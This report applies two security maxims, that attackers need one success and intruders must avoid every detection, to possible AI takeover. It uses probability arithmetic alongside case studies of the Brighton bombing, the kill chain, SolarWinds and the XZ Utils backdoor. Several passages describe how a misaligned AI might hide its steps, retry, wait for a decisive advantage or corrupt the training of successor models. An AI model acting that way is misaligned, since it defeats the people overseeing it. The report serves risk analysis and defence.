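# One success or one detection: two security maxims applied to AI takeover

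## The two maxims and the arithmetic behind them

The defender's dilemma is the security maxim that an attacker needs only one success, while the defender must stop every attempt. In *Transform the Defender's Dilemma into the Defender's Advantage*, Zeltser quotes the wording common among people who protect company networks, that defenders "must be right all the time" and the attacker "just once", and argues against it. The idea did not start with computer networks, and the IRA's statement after the 1984 Brighton bomb is a famous version. The intruder's dilemma is the reply that an intruder has to hide every trace, while a defender needs to notice only one. Bejtlich (2009) named this reply in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*.

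Some researchers think that a future AI system might try to take power from human institutions, and the two maxims suggest very different odds of stopping it. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025), a post written partly with AI assistance, starts from the defender's dilemma, in which offence often wins because the defence has to secure many weak points and the offence needs only one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes some experts who expect monitoring to detect and prevent dangerous behaviour by AI systems, and others who find human extinction a plausible outcome.

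### The terms

Both maxims assume an attacker with a goal. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, but researchers also use the word more loosely. Bengio and colleagues count any propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society, such as when a chatbot threatened a user although nobody had meant it to. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a sense used in discussions of takeover, in which a model is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". The maxims apply to misalignment in something like this takeover sense. A system working towards an outcome that humans would stop has a reason to conceal its steps and to try again if it fails, whereas a chatbot that blurts out a threat has no plan to conceal.

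In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity's future in a way that humans cannot reverse. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* similarly describes AI systems seizing power in a way that leads to human disempowerment. Takeover is narrower than "loss of control", which covers any situation where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humans could lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. Neither maxim applies well to that kind of disaster, because there is no attacker who must stay hidden and no attempt to foil.

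An AI, or a group of AIs, has a decisive strategic advantage when it would succeed in taking over if it tried. Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* distinguishes several types of this advantage and connects it to the first critical try, which is the first time humans depend on an AI's motives because it could take over if it chose to. Carlsmith adds in a footnote that the boundary is not sharp, because any attempt succeeds with some probability and there may be a succession of AI systems, each more likely to succeed than the one before.

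An attempt is one try at the attacker's goal, and it may consist of many steps. Breaking into a single computer is usually only one step, which gives the intruder a foothold, or first access, well short of the goal. Detection is the moment when someone recognises a trace as evidence of an attack, so a suspicious log entry that nobody reads is only a trace. The response is whatever people then do to stop the attacker, and it may be late, partial or absent.

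### At least one success

Suppose an attacker makes *n* attempts, each with the same probability *p* of success, and that the outcome of one attempt has no bearing on the others. The probability that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of at least one success is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 5%, the defender stops nineteen attempts in twenty on average, but over 20 attempts the attacker still has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, because (0.95)^20 is about 0.36. At 60 attempts that chance reaches 95%. If the attempts never run out, any *p* above zero is enough for the attacker to succeed eventually, and this is the mathematical core of the defender's dilemma.

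### Staying unnoticed

Now take a single attempt that consists of *k* steps, and suppose that at each step the attacker runs a risk *d* that someone notices. The probability of getting through all the steps unnoticed is

Q = (1 − *d*)^*k*

An attacker who must take ten steps, each with a 10% risk of detection, has a (0.90)^10, or 35%, chance of going undetected. The defender needs only one detection, so a defender who misses each step 90% of the time still notices this attacker about two times in three.

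The risk of detection at each step depends on how long the step takes and how closely anyone is watching. *Defense in Depth* (2019) models detection as a steady rate, so the probability of passing one defence unnoticed is e^(−λτ), where λ is the rate at which defenders discover intruders and τ is the time the intruder needs. If defenders take ten days on average to notice an intruder and each step takes one day, the intruder has a 37% chance of completing ten steps unnoticed. At half a day per step, the chance rises to 61%. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, notes that speeding up attack and defence by the same factor does not change a single attempt's chance of success, although a faster attacker can make more attempts in a month. He also notes that attackers often work slowly on purpose to avoid setting off alerts, which the steady-rate model leaves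 out.

### How the two combine

We can combine the two formulas by assuming that an attempt succeeds whenever it goes unnoticed. The *p* in the defender's dilemma then equals the (1 − *d*)^*k* of the intruder's dilemma. This assumption favours the attacker, since an unnoticed attempt can still fail for other reasons, but it simplifies the arithmetic.

The attacker with ten steps and a 10% risk of detection at each has a 35% chance of staying hidden. If being noticed ends only the current attempt, and the attacker gets five attempts, the chance that at least one goes unnoticed is 1 − (1 − 0.35)^5, or 88%. The defenders probably lose, even though they still catch about two attempts in three.

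In a single attempt, if only half of all detections bring a response that stops the attacker, the risk of being stopped at each step falls from 10% to 5%. The attacker's chance of success then rises from 35% to (0.95)^10, or 60%. This assumes that each detection is a separate chance to respond. If people instead decide once, at the first detection, whether to respond, and decline half the time, the attacker's chance of success is 67%.

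With *r* for the share of detections that bring an effective response, one expression covers all of this:

P = 1 − [1 − (1 − *rd*)^*k*]^*n*

Five attempts and a response to half of all detections together give the attacker about 99%.

The expression can favour the defender just as heavily. If attackers must take 24 steps instead of ten, and every detection brings a response, five attempts give them about a 34% chance of success, roughly the same as one attempt at ten steps. With 67 steps, 500 attempts give them 35%. The defender therefore needs only 43 more steps at which the attack might be noticed to offset a hundredfold increase in attempts. Lohn, who studies how cyber defence would fare if AI let attackers launch huge numbers of varied attacks, reaches the same result in a fuller model. In one of his examples, a hundred thousand separate attackers face 15 defences, each of which takes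 about 20 tries to break, with a 5% chance of detection at every try. The chance that any of them gets through is below 5%. Doubling the number of defences, the tries each one takes to break, or the detection rate reduces that chance to about one in a hundred million.

Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026), written for security managers, calls this nesting "OR-of-ANDs". An attacker must get past every layer on a path, and the layers' failure rates multiply, so three layers that each fail 10% of the time let through one attack in a thousand. But the attacker needs only one path, and an attacker who tries a hundred such paths gets through at least one 9.5% of the time. The Alliance thinks attackers hold the structural advantage today because organisations keep adding paths faster than they can guard them. Lohn is more hopeful about layers. Both use the same algebra but disagree about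 how many real paths and layers there are.

### What independence hides

All these figures assume that attempts and steps are independent, which they rarely are in practice. Lohn gives the simplest case, a worm that tries one technique a million times. A defence that holds against the first try will typically hold against the rest, so the worm has in effect tried only once.

Shared uncertainty of this sort helps the defender when it correlates an attacker's attempts, but helps the intruder when it correlates the steps of an intrusion. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the attacker's technique never works and a 50% chance that it succeeds on 10% of tries. The average success rate is still 5%, but 20 attempts now give a 44% chance of at least one success, not 64%. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the defenders' monitoring detects nothing and a 50% chance that it catches 20%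 of steps. The average chance of detection per step is still 10%, but the chance of getting through ten steps unnoticed is 55%, not 35%. This second effect is easy to overlook, and a monitoring system that nobody has tested against a determined adversary may well either work or fail completely.

Attackers also learn. An attacker who starts from scratch at every try needs about 4,600 tries on average to pass ten defences at once if each fails 43% of the time. If a broken defence stays broken, so that the attacker can move on to the next, Lohn's formula gives about 13. Defenders learn too. According to *Toward a Theory of Cyber Attacks* (2019), every move an attacker makes can leak information about the technique behind it. Lohn assumes that one discovery lets the defenders repair everything the intruder had broken. He leaves out that changing a password or patching a program also shuts out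 every other attacker who was relying on the old password or the flaw. Whether *p* rises or falls from one attempt to the next depends on whether the attacker or the defenders learn more from the failure.

Finally, attackers can choose their route and their moment. The Cloud Security Alliance compares two routes to the same company data. An attack through the well-guarded database has a one in a billion chance of success, while one through a developer's personal computer has a chance of about one in two thousand. A sensible attacker would take the easier route, so an average over routes understates the danger. *AI could defeat all of us combined* describes the superintelligence Nick Bostrom imagines, which would avoid any takeover attempt that humans might be able to detect and stop. Such an attacker would not leave a long record of failed attempts.

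### Four questions

Each part of the combined formula corresponds to something one can ask about a real contest.

1. Does one success end the contest? The chance of at least one success matters most when one is enough. A takeover that humans cannot reverse would end the contest by definition. A foothold would not, so it matters what people are counting when they say that the attacker needs to win "once".

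2. How many steps must stay hidden? This is *k*. Bengio and colleagues think that loss of control would require AI systems to use several capabilities in sequence, over extended periods and in the real world, which suggests a large number. But a step that passes for ordinary work hardly needs hiding, and neither does a step taken when nobody can intervene any longer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) is about AI agents to which companies hand over parts of their own AI research, with permissions like an employee's. An agent in that position starts out past many of the barriers that an outside intruder has to cross.

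3. Does one detection stop the attacker? This is *r*. Someone has to believe the evidence, have the authority to act on it, and act in time on all of the attacker's footholds and not just the one that showed.

4. Who can try again, and at what cost? This is *n*, and for human attackers money and labour limit it. Guido (2014), in *C2*, a message to a security mailing list, objected to the defender's dilemma on just this ground: attackers have limited resources and cannot invest equally in every opportunity. SecurityWeek, reporting on a RAND study of security spending, described the defender's job as making the lucky break too expensive to find. The costs for an AI are harder to state. Humans might shut down or retrain a system they had caught, but the next attempt need not come from the same system. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes a cycle in which misaligned agents influence the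 training of more capable successors, so that those are misaligned as well.

The answers differ across seven cases. Two are historical: the Brighton bomb of 1984, which led to the IRA's statement, and network intrusions, which gave rise to the reply about detection. Two are thought experiments, one about a superintelligence that waits until it can win and one about a thousand plotting AIs that judge their chances differently. The other three are current: the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models; other unauthorised actions by AI agents that year, including attempts to hack government websites and outside companies; and what people do after they catch an AI.

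## The Brighton bomb of 1984

The best-known wording of the defender's dilemma comes from the Provisional IRA, a paramilitary group that fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland. In 1981 ten republican prisoners starved themselves to death in a protest over political status. The IRA's leaders held the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, responsible and decided to kill her. IRA members scouted the Conservative Party's annual conferences in 1982 and 1983 and chose the October 1984 conference in Brighton, where Thatcher and much of her cabinet would be sleeping in the Grand Hotel.

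### The bomb and the statement

On 15 September 1984 Patrick Magee, an experienced IRA bomb-maker, took room 629 on the sixth floor. He signed in as Roy Walsh and paid £180 in cash for three nights, as the journalist Rory Carroll recounts in *Strange case of ‘Roy Walsh’, the bomber who tried to kill Thatcher*. Couriers brought him the materials. He wrapped the bomb in plastic to mask its smell, hid it behind the side panel of the bath, and left on 18 September with the timer running.

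The bomb went off at 2.54 on the morning of 12 October and sent a five-tonne chimney stack down through the floors below. It killed five people: the MP Sir Anthony Berry, Roberta Wakeham, Eric Taylor, Jeanne Shattock, and Muriel Maclean, who had been asleep in room 629 and died of her injuries a month later. It injured 34 others. Leon Brittan, the Home Secretary, told the House of Commons that the bombers had meant to kill most of the cabinet (Hansard, 1984), but no cabinet minister died.

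Thatcher was still at work in the sitting room of her first-floor suite. The blast wrecked her bathroom, and Carroll thinks it would almost certainly have killed or seriously injured her had she been in it. Thatcher herself thought she would have escaped with minor cuts, according to the Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document* (2004). She opened the conference session at 9.30 that morning.

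The IRA claimed responsibility within hours. It conceded that it had been unlucky that day, then added a line that people still quote. *On This Day, 1984* (2016), from the republican newspaper An Phoblacht, gives the wording as "we only have to be lucky once – you will have to be lucky always". The statement ended by promising that there would be no war if Ireland had peace.

### What the authorities knew beforehand

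Two days after the explosion, The Sunday Times' *Intelligence warnings that were ignored* (1984) reported that the armed forces had gone on alert on the Wednesday of conference week because intelligence pointed to an IRA attack somewhere in Britain. A Scotland Yard source told the newspaper that the alert had gone to police forces around the country, including Sussex police, who were guarding the conference. Sussex police denied receiving any warning.

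The official inquiry, by Hoddinott, a senior officer from another force, took a milder view. According to Brittan's summary to the Commons in January 1985, Sussex police had access to all the relevant intelligence and took proper account of it, but communicated threat levels badly within the force (Hansard, 1985). These accounts conflict over who received the alert but, more importantly, nobody claims that the intelligence named Brighton, the hotel or the prime minister.

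The authorities had some physical clues. An arms find at Pangbourne in 1983 had included a timer that could delay an explosion by up to 42 days, so police knew that a bomber might come and go long before a conference. A cache found in Salcey Forest in January 1984 held six long-delay timers, numbered from one to seven with number four missing. The name Roy Walsh was also a clue, because the real Roy Walsh was an IRA bomber then in an English prison. Carroll thinks that a check of recent guests might have caught the name. Michael Hayes, the IRA planner who sent Magee to Brighton, told Carroll that he had called Magee an idiot for using it.

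Nobody made that check, and the police search of the hotel was limited. Hoddinott found that no British force would have searched the whole building, because a full search would have taken weeks and closed the hotel to the public. He did criticise the search of the first floor, where ministers were staying. Officers searched two of the three suites that mattered, missing Brittan's. Carroll told The Sunday Post that the police had feared striking miners would storm the conference, and had not imagined a bomb.

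### Finding the bomber

After the explosion, the missing timer helped detectives estimate when the bomb had been planted. All the timers from Salcey Forest appeared to have the same delay, a little over 24 days, so detectives counted back from 12 October to 17 September and looked at who had occupied the rooms nearest the blast. Police also traced some 800 guests from 50 countries, according to The Herald, and could account for everyone except Roy Walsh. In January 1985, a palm print on his registration card matched one that police in Norwich had taken from Magee when he was a teenager.

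The police kept the match secret and waited for him to return to Britain, while Irish police watched him in Dublin at their request. In March he slipped away. In June he planted another bomb in a London hotel near Buckingham Palace, with a timer set for late July. By then the authorities knew who had bombed Brighton, but not where he was.

On 22 June 1985, officers trailing another IRA man, Peter Sherry, saw him meet Magee at Carlisle railway station. They could have arrested both men there, but followed them to a flat in Glasgow, where police arrested five IRA members and found a list of planned bombings with a tick beside the London hotel. Bomb disposal officers made that device safe. The group had planned sixteen bombs, most of them in seaside resorts. Ian Robinson, one of the arresting officers, told Hello Rayo in *How the IRA gang who plotted to kill Mrs Thatcher* that he considered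 stopping this campaign a bigger success than catching Magee.

A court convicted Magee in June 1986. He received eight life sentences, and the judge recommended that he serve at least 35 years. He served 14 and left prison in 1999 under the Good Friday Agreement, the 1998 peace settlement for Northern Ireland.

### The later attempts

In January 1985, Merlyn Rees, a former Home Secretary, warned the Commons that the paramilitaries would try again. Thatcher remained the IRA's top target. The government spent £800,000 on security at Downing Street, including gates at the end of the street. The IRA considered detonating a car bomb nearby as Thatcher's car passed, but its leaders rejected the plan because it would probably have killed bystanders and harmed the IRA politically. In June 1990 it bombed the Carlton Club, a London club popular with Conservative MPs, injuring 20 people, one of whom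 died a year later.

The leaders then approved an attack with mortars, which could fire over the new gates. IRA members bought a van, cut a hole in its roof and covered it with painted tape. Thatcher resigned in November 1990, before the IRA was ready, and it went ahead with the attack, now against her successor, John Major.

On 7 February 1991 a driver parked the van about 200 yards from Downing Street and escaped on a motorcycle. A few minutes later, as a policeman walked over to look at it, the van launched three 140-pound shells. Major was meeting senior ministers about the Gulf War. One shell exploded in the garden, about 30 yards from the meeting, and the other two overshot. Blast protection on the windows spared the ministers. Four people suffered minor injuries, and the meeting resumed in another room within ten minutes.

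The IRA never killed a prime minister. It declared a ceasefire in 1994 and ended it in 1996. Its prisoners were released under the 1998 agreement, while Northern Ireland remained part of the United Kingdom.

### Hitting a target and winning the contest

The IRA's line about luck blurs the difference between hitting a target and winning the contest, a difference that matters for the rest of this report. An attacker hits a target when an attempt achieves its immediate purpose, such as a death, and wins the contest when it gets what it is fighting for. The IRA was fighting for a British withdrawal from Ireland, and killing the prime minister would have been a means to that end.

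According to *The Iron Lady and the IRA*, a study of how the bombing affected Thatcher, republicans thought that her death, after those of her colleague Airey Neave and the Queen's cousin Lord Mountbatten, would make the British ask whether staying in Northern Ireland was worth it. But the two earlier killings had hardened Thatcher's attitude. After Brighton, the Conservatives went from trailing Labour in the summer polls to leading by nine points in November, though the gain had faded by the end of the year. Thatcher also took a harder line in her talks with the Irish government, because she feared looking as if the IRA had bombed her to the negotiating table.

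Magee disagreed, arguing in a 2000 interview quoted by An Phoblacht that Britain had been able to sustain the war as long as it stayed inside Northern Ireland, and that Brighton had ended that containment. Republicans also pointed to the Anglo-Irish Agreement of November 1985, which gave the Irish government a consultative role in Northern Ireland. *The Iron Lady and the IRA* traces the agreement to talks already under way and to earlier IRA attacks in England that had persuaded Thatcher to seek Irish help with security. On that account, violence did change British policy, but towards closer cooperation against the IRA.

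All of this evidence comes from a bomb that missed its main target, and nobody knows what Britain would have done if most of the cabinet had died. When Thatcher resigned, the IRA transferred its plan for the mortar attack to Major, because it was attacking the office of prime minister, which he took over within days. This suggests that one success would probably have changed British politics a great deal without ending the conflict.

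The IRA's closing offer of peace suggests it understood this. It was threatening to keep doing harm until Britain left Northern Ireland, and a lucky attack would add to the pressure to leave.

### Few steps to hide, and people to replace those caught

As a single attempt, the Brighton bombing suited the attacker. Carroll doubts that more than four people were involved at the hotel, and they were exposed for only three days. The bomb then sat behind a bath panel for more than three weeks while guests came and went, and nobody had to do anything more. The plot therefore had few steps at which anyone might have noticed it, and the risk at each was low. The mortar team needed months to prepare, but its van was exposed at the launch site for only a few minutes.

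One detection before the explosion would probably have saved the people in the hotel, even though Carroll suspects that the bomb had a device to hinder anyone who tried to disarm it. But it would not have stopped the IRA. Magee got the Brighton job because police had already arrested two other members of the IRA's unit for attacks in England, and after his own arrest, other people built the mortars. By then the IRA had learned to protect its specialists, and it sent two of them back to Ireland before the mortar attack to keep them from being caught.

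The organisation could therefore try again, but not often. Brighton took more than two years to prepare, and the mortar attack came more than six years later. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Security (Bomb explosion at the Grand Hotel, Brighton)* (2014) lists a Downing Street telegram about a press report that Brighton was the IRA's second attempt on Thatcher's life, which would make three attempts on a prime minister. "Always" therefore meant two or three times. If each attempt had a one-in-four chance, which is only a guess, three would give the IRA a 58% chance of at least one success, which is alarming for a government but far from the certainty that the slogan suggests.

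### Detection from inside: the Real IRA

The Real IRA, a splinter group that opposed the peace process, shows how such odds change when the defender has people inside the organisation. In early 2001 The Irish Times' *Heavily infiltrated `Real IRA' needs to `get lucky' only once* listed the group's recent attacks. Soldiers defused a 100-pound booby trap at a police station and a 1,000-pound landmine in County Armagh. Police in County Fermanagh stopped a van carrying a mortar bomb and arrested four men. A mortar bomb fired at an army barracks in Derry failed to explode. A bomb exploded under a police car in Cookstown, but the two officers inside survived.

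The newspaper attributed the number of foiled attacks to agents working for British military intelligence and the police on both sides of the border. It did not say which attacks the agents had given away, and the bombs in Derry and Cookstown still reached their targets. Even a better hotel search covers only one building on one day, while an informer may hear about every plan the group makes, early enough that many steps remain. Extra attempts then help the attacker less, because the same informer may expose all of them. The Real IRA responded by looking for recruits with no known record, which made its members harder to identify but presumably less experienced.

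The Provisional IRA had an informer too, and the case shows how much depends on the response to a detection. In 1983 Magee planned to bomb a pub used by soldiers in Lancashire, but his contact in England was passing the details to the police. Magee noticed he was under surveillance and escaped to Dublin. The police had prevented the attack without catching the bomber, and a year later he planted the bomb at the Grand Hotel.

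### From assassination to seizing power

An assassin needs to succeed at only one moment. Magee was in Cork when his bomb exploded, and the IRA had nothing more to do in Brighton. Someone who seizes power also has to keep it, by getting people to obey or making their obedience unnecessary, and by dealing with everyone who resists. That work continues after the attack becomes public. Parliament, the army, the police and the civil service would have survived even if the bomb had killed Thatcher and most of her ministers, and they would have had every reason to hunt down the killers.

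An AI takeover therefore requires winning the contest. Killing a leader or crippling an institution would be only one step towards that, so the IRA's slogan exaggerates how far one lucky success would take an AI. Other parts of the comparison hold. Like the IRA, an AI might prepare far ahead and leave the dangerous part dormant, and if humans caught one system, others might replace it. Defenders might also be watching for the wrong threat, as the police in Brighton were.

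Having to keep control is a disadvantage for the attacker only while some institutions can still fight back. The police took eight months after the explosion to find Magee, and by finding him they stopped a campaign of sixteen bombs. After a successful takeover, nobody would be able to run such an investigation.

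## Network intrusions: the reply that defenders need one detection

Bejtlich's reply to the defender's dilemma rests on a difference between planting a bomb and breaking into a computer network. The Brighton bomb lay behind a bath panel for more than three weeks, and the bombers only had to wait. Most network intruders have to keep working after they get in. A spy, for example, has to find the right files, copy them and send them out, perhaps for months, inside a system that somebody else runs and may be watching.

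### Bejtlich's two slides

By 2009 Richard Bejtlich, a specialist in detecting intrusions, had argued the point on and off for three years with members of a security mailing list. He then put it on two slides. On the first slide, an intruder needs to exploit only one victim to compromise the whole enterprise. Bejtlich accepted this for most organisations, where a foothold on one machine quickly led to the others. On the second, the defender needs to detect only one indicator of the intruder's presence to start responding. An indicator is any information that describes an intrusion, such as the address of a server the intruder uses.

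The first slide ends with the intruder having compromised the enterprise, while the second ends with the defender having a reason to start responding. Bejtlich claimed no more than that, but this is easy to forget when the maxim is shortened to "the defender needs one detection".

Bejtlich also thought that larger intrusions are more likely to be noticed, because even one compromised computer offers many indicators and each additional one adds more. Suppose each compromised machine carries an independent 2% chance of revealing the intruder. An intruder on five machines then goes unnoticed about 90% of the time, and one on a hundred machines only about 13% of the time. An intruder who wants a single document can limit this risk by compromising only a few machines, but controlling the whole network requires compromising many.

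All this depends on what Bejtlich calls visibility. An indicator helps only if somebody records it and looks at the record, and the security team often cannot arrange that because other departments own the computers. He hoped the argument would help security teams get the access they needed. Where they lack it, the chance of detection, 2% in the example, may be close to zero, and the intruder then risks very little by spreading to more machines.

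In a follow-up, *Incident Detection Paradigms*, Bejtlich (2009) responded to people who thought the best intruders were impossible to detect. He argued that, generally, nobody can hide perfectly, continuously and for ever. He conceded that intruders who stay briefly and take little are harder to catch, but thought this suited defenders, since such intruders also gain less. This is a fair argument for espionage, where the gain grows with time, but a weaker one if the intruder needs only one short visit to do something irreversible.

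Bejtlich also doubted that defenders could learn enough about intruders to automate the whole job. He asked why a system that can recognise an attack for certain does not simply block it. He recommended treating every alert as the start of an investigation, and keeping records that analysts could search again whenever they learned of a new indicator. Analysts can therefore detect an intrusion from a trace it left long before.

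### The kill chain

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) developed the reply in more detail in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They worked at Lockheed Martin, an American arms manufacturer that foreign spies had good reason to target. They divided an intrusion into seven stages and called the sequence a "kill chain", the US military's term for the steps from finding a target to striking it.

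1. **Reconnaissance.** The intruders choose their targets and study them, for instance by collecting email addresses from conference websites.
2. **Weaponisation.** They combine code that exploits a software flaw with a program that gives them remote access, and pack both into an ordinary-looking file such as a PDF.
3. **Delivery.** They get the file to the target. Between 2004 and 2010, Lockheed Martin's response team mostly saw email attachments, websites and USB sticks.
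4. **Exploitation.** The code runs, either through a flaw in a program or because someone tricked the user into running it.
5. **Installation.** The code installs a backdoor, a hidden way for the intruders to get back in.
6. **Command and control.** The infected computer contacts a server that the intruders run, and they can now type commands inside the network.
7. **Actions on objectives.** Only now can the intruders do what they came for. Usually they collect data and send it out, though they may also destroy data or use the computer to reach others.

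An intruder has to complete every stage, so blocking any one stage stops the attempt. Hutchins and colleagues concluded that, contrary to conventional wisdom, intruders have no inherent advantage over defenders.

The claim that defenders need one detection is about a single attempt, and its proponents knew that these attackers would keep trying. They argued that repetition exposes the attacker. Developing new tools is expensive, so intruders reuse old ones, and anything they reuse can help defenders recognise them.

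In their example, five people received an email about an aerospace conference on 3 March 2009, with a PDF that exploited a flaw Adobe had not yet patched. The response team noticed the attachment and analysed it. The next day a second email arrived, about a missile defence conference, and the analysts recognised the sender's email address and the backdoor. The third email, on 23 March, came from a new address, went to new recipients, promised pictures of celebrities without make-up, and carried a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw unknown to Microsoft. But the sender had used the same IP address as in the second attempt, and the file contained the same backdoor. The team blocked it. Microsoft acknowledged the flaw ten days later and patched it in May.

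The intruders had used a brand-new exploit, probably their most valuable tool, but the attack failed because they had saved effort on its other stages. This shows well how defenders can learn faster than attackers. However, the defenders chose this example themselves, and few organisations have a team that can take apart malicious files within a day. Hutchins and colleagues noted that an intruder who changed every stage of the attack could still get through.

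The kill chain also sets a stricter standard than Bejtlich's slide, because defenders must block a stage, not just detect one, to break the chain. Hutchins and colleagues list detection separately from five ways of acting against the intruder, such as denying access or disrupting the attack. They add that defenders who detect a late stage should assume that every earlier stage has already succeeded. Detection at the end of the seventh and last stage comes too late to break the chain.

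### Getting in and getting something done

In *Five Lies and a Truth*, David Bianco (2021), then a security engineer at the American retailer Target, objected to the defender's dilemma mainly because the saying that an attacker needs to be right only once describes just the initial point of entry. If an intrusion has seven stages, the saying covers only the first few. Bianco argued that what matters is what the attacker does after an exploit provides a foothold. Over the whole attack the burden reverses, because defenders need only one detection. He calls this the attacker's dilemma, another name for the intruder's dilemma.

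Bianco and Bejtlich agree about detection but seem to differ about how much an intruder gains from a foothold. Bejtlich thought an intruder with a foothold had usually almost won, while Bianco treats the foothold as the start of a long period in which the intruder can be detected. Both can be right about different networks. Where a single password opens everything, an intruder has hardly any steps left after getting in, so the defender's dilemma is a fair description.

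*The Defender's Dilemma* (Libicki, Ablon and Webb, 2015), a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, treats the defender's problem mainly as one of cost. An organisation should minimise its combined security spending and losses from attacks, although it can only guess at the losses its spending has prevented. The study's model gives each organisation numerical values for external hardness, its ability to keep attackers from gaining a foothold, and internal hardness, its ability to keep a foothold from becoming a compromise of the whole system. An attack has to get past both, so their failure rates multiply.

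So *The Defender's Dilemma* does not assume that one lapse at the border loses everything, but it is still pessimistic about defence. The 18 security chiefs whom Libicki and colleagues interviewed mostly thought that attackers had the advantage and would keep it, though the sample was too small and informal to support statistics. Attackers respond to new defences with countermeasures, and in the study's model organisations spend about a third of what they save in losses on the defences themselves. Libicki and colleagues think that ordinary criminals may give up on a hard target because it is unprofitable, but that a system has to be close to impenetrable to keep out a determined state intelligence service.

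### SolarWinds

The best-known test of these ideas involved such a service. SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells software for managing computer networks. Its Orion product had about 33,000 customers in 2020, including parts of the US government. Orion needed access to much of a network to manage it, so anyone who controlled Orion would have that access too. The intruders, whom the American security company FireEye later identified as the Russian group APT29, broke into SolarWinds and used its software updates to reach its customers.

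Investigators now date the break-in earlier than they first did. In January 2021, SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* placed the earliest suspicious activity in September 2019, and ITPro's *SolarWinds hackers first breached systems in September 2019* gives the day as 4 September. A few months later, SolarWinds reported evidence that the intruders had been inside since January 2019 or earlier. They had read employees' email and probably copied source code.

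In October 2019 the intruders tested whether they could slip changes into Orion without anyone noticing. From 20 February 2020 they inserted a backdoor, which FireEye later named SUNBURST. They altered the product while SolarWinds's build system was assembling it, so programmers who reviewed the unaltered source code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds shipped the affected versions to customers between March and June as normal updates. In June the intruders removed their code from the build system.

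Krebs on Security (2020) reported in the week of the discovery that, according to a SolarWinds filing, fewer than 18,000 customers may have installed an affected version. SolarWinds later estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 of them. Some customers never installed the update, others ran it on servers without internet access, and the intruders were selective among the rest. CyberScoop's *How FireEye attributed the SolarWinds hacking campaign to Russian spies* reports that nine US government agencies were among the victims.

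This restraint makes sense if Bejtlich was right about size. The intruders had a way into thousands of networks and used it in well under 1% of them. Every extra victim would have given them more intelligence, but also added another security team that might detect them.

### Traces that nobody understood

Several people did notice signs of the breach. According to Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (2023), which draws on reporting by Wired, the US Justice Department saw unusual traffic in late May 2020 between a server running a trial version of Orion and an unfamiliar outside system. The investigators asked SolarWinds for help, but its engineers could not find a flaw in their code, and the department bought the product in August. According to ReversingLabs, a security vendor that also drew on Wired's story, Microsoft and Mandiant, FireEye's incident-response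 arm, had come across the breach at the same time.

SolarWinds found two earlier customer reports that it now suspects were related. It had investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies but did not find the cause. That fits the Justice Department's case, although SolarWinds did not name the customer. The second report came in November 2020, and the company did not find the backdoor then either.

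Another trace turned up at an American think tank, where the security company Volexity had been fighting the same intruders since late 2019. The intruders had been in the think tank's network for years before anyone noticed. Volexity removed them, and they came back through a flaw in the organisation's email server. It removed them again, and in July 2020 they returned through Orion, as Bloomberg's *Hacking Spree by Suspected Russians Included U.S. Think Tank* recounts. Reuters' *Experts who wrestled with SolarWinds hackers say cleanup could take months* (2020) describes one of these returns, in which the intruders went straight back to the email and Steven Adair's team at Volexity spotted them in the logs while still finishing the clean-up.

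Volexity had detected the attackers more than once and responded each time, but still did not know how they had got in the last time. At the Justice Department, trained people saw a real trace, took it seriously, and asked the right company about it, yet reached the wrong conclusion. The department came close to a detection in the strict sense, but several near misses do not amount to the one detection a defender needs.

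### The second phone

A small observation exposed the campaign. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told two House committees that in late November 2020 a FireEye system flagged a second phone registered to an employee's account to receive login codes. People often register a second phone when they buy a new one, but someone at FireEye asked the employee, and he had not registered it. In Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia*, Mandia recalls that the episode began as a "severity-zero alert".

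FireEye put more than 100 people on the investigation and worked almost around the clock. On 8 December it announced that a state-sponsored attacker had breached it, though it still did not know how. After exhausting nearly every other lead, its analysts took apart FireEye's copy of Orion and found the backdoor. They told SolarWinds on 12 December and published the indicators the next day so that other organisations could search their own networks for signs of it.

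By then the intruders had been inside SolarWinds for at least about 23 months. Almost ten months had passed since they began inserting the backdoor, and more than six since the Justice Department noticed the odd traffic. WIRED reports that they had spent four to nine months in their victims' networks.

The case supports Bejtlich's argument in some ways and weakens it in others. One alert, which most companies would probably have ignored, ended an operation that had fooled the US government and some of the world's largest technology companies. The detection also helped the other victims, who, according to Mandia, had no idea of the intrusion until the authorities or a business partner told them. The intruders had used the same backdoor everywhere, so one discovery exposed the rest, much as the reused backdoor had given away the third email at Lockheed Martin.

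However, FireEye's business is investigating intrusions, and it detected the campaign only because the spies broke into its own network. If they hadn't, the campaign might have run much longer.

### A backdoor that someone caught in time

A similar attack in 2024 ended much earlier. Most Linux systems include XZ Utils, a set of free data-compression tools. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to the project for more than two years and became one of its maintainers. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that would have let its owner take over affected computers through SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote machines. About five weeks later Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer testing the speed of a database, noticed that SSH logins were taking about half a second longer than they should have. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published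 his findings on 29 March. By then the backdoor had reached only test and early-release versions of a few Linux systems, and their maintainers withdrew it within days. One detection ended an attempt that had taken years to prepare, before the attacker could use the backdoor widely. But Freund was not looking for an intruder, and nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan, who may have since tried the same thing elsewhere under another name.

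### How long intruders stay

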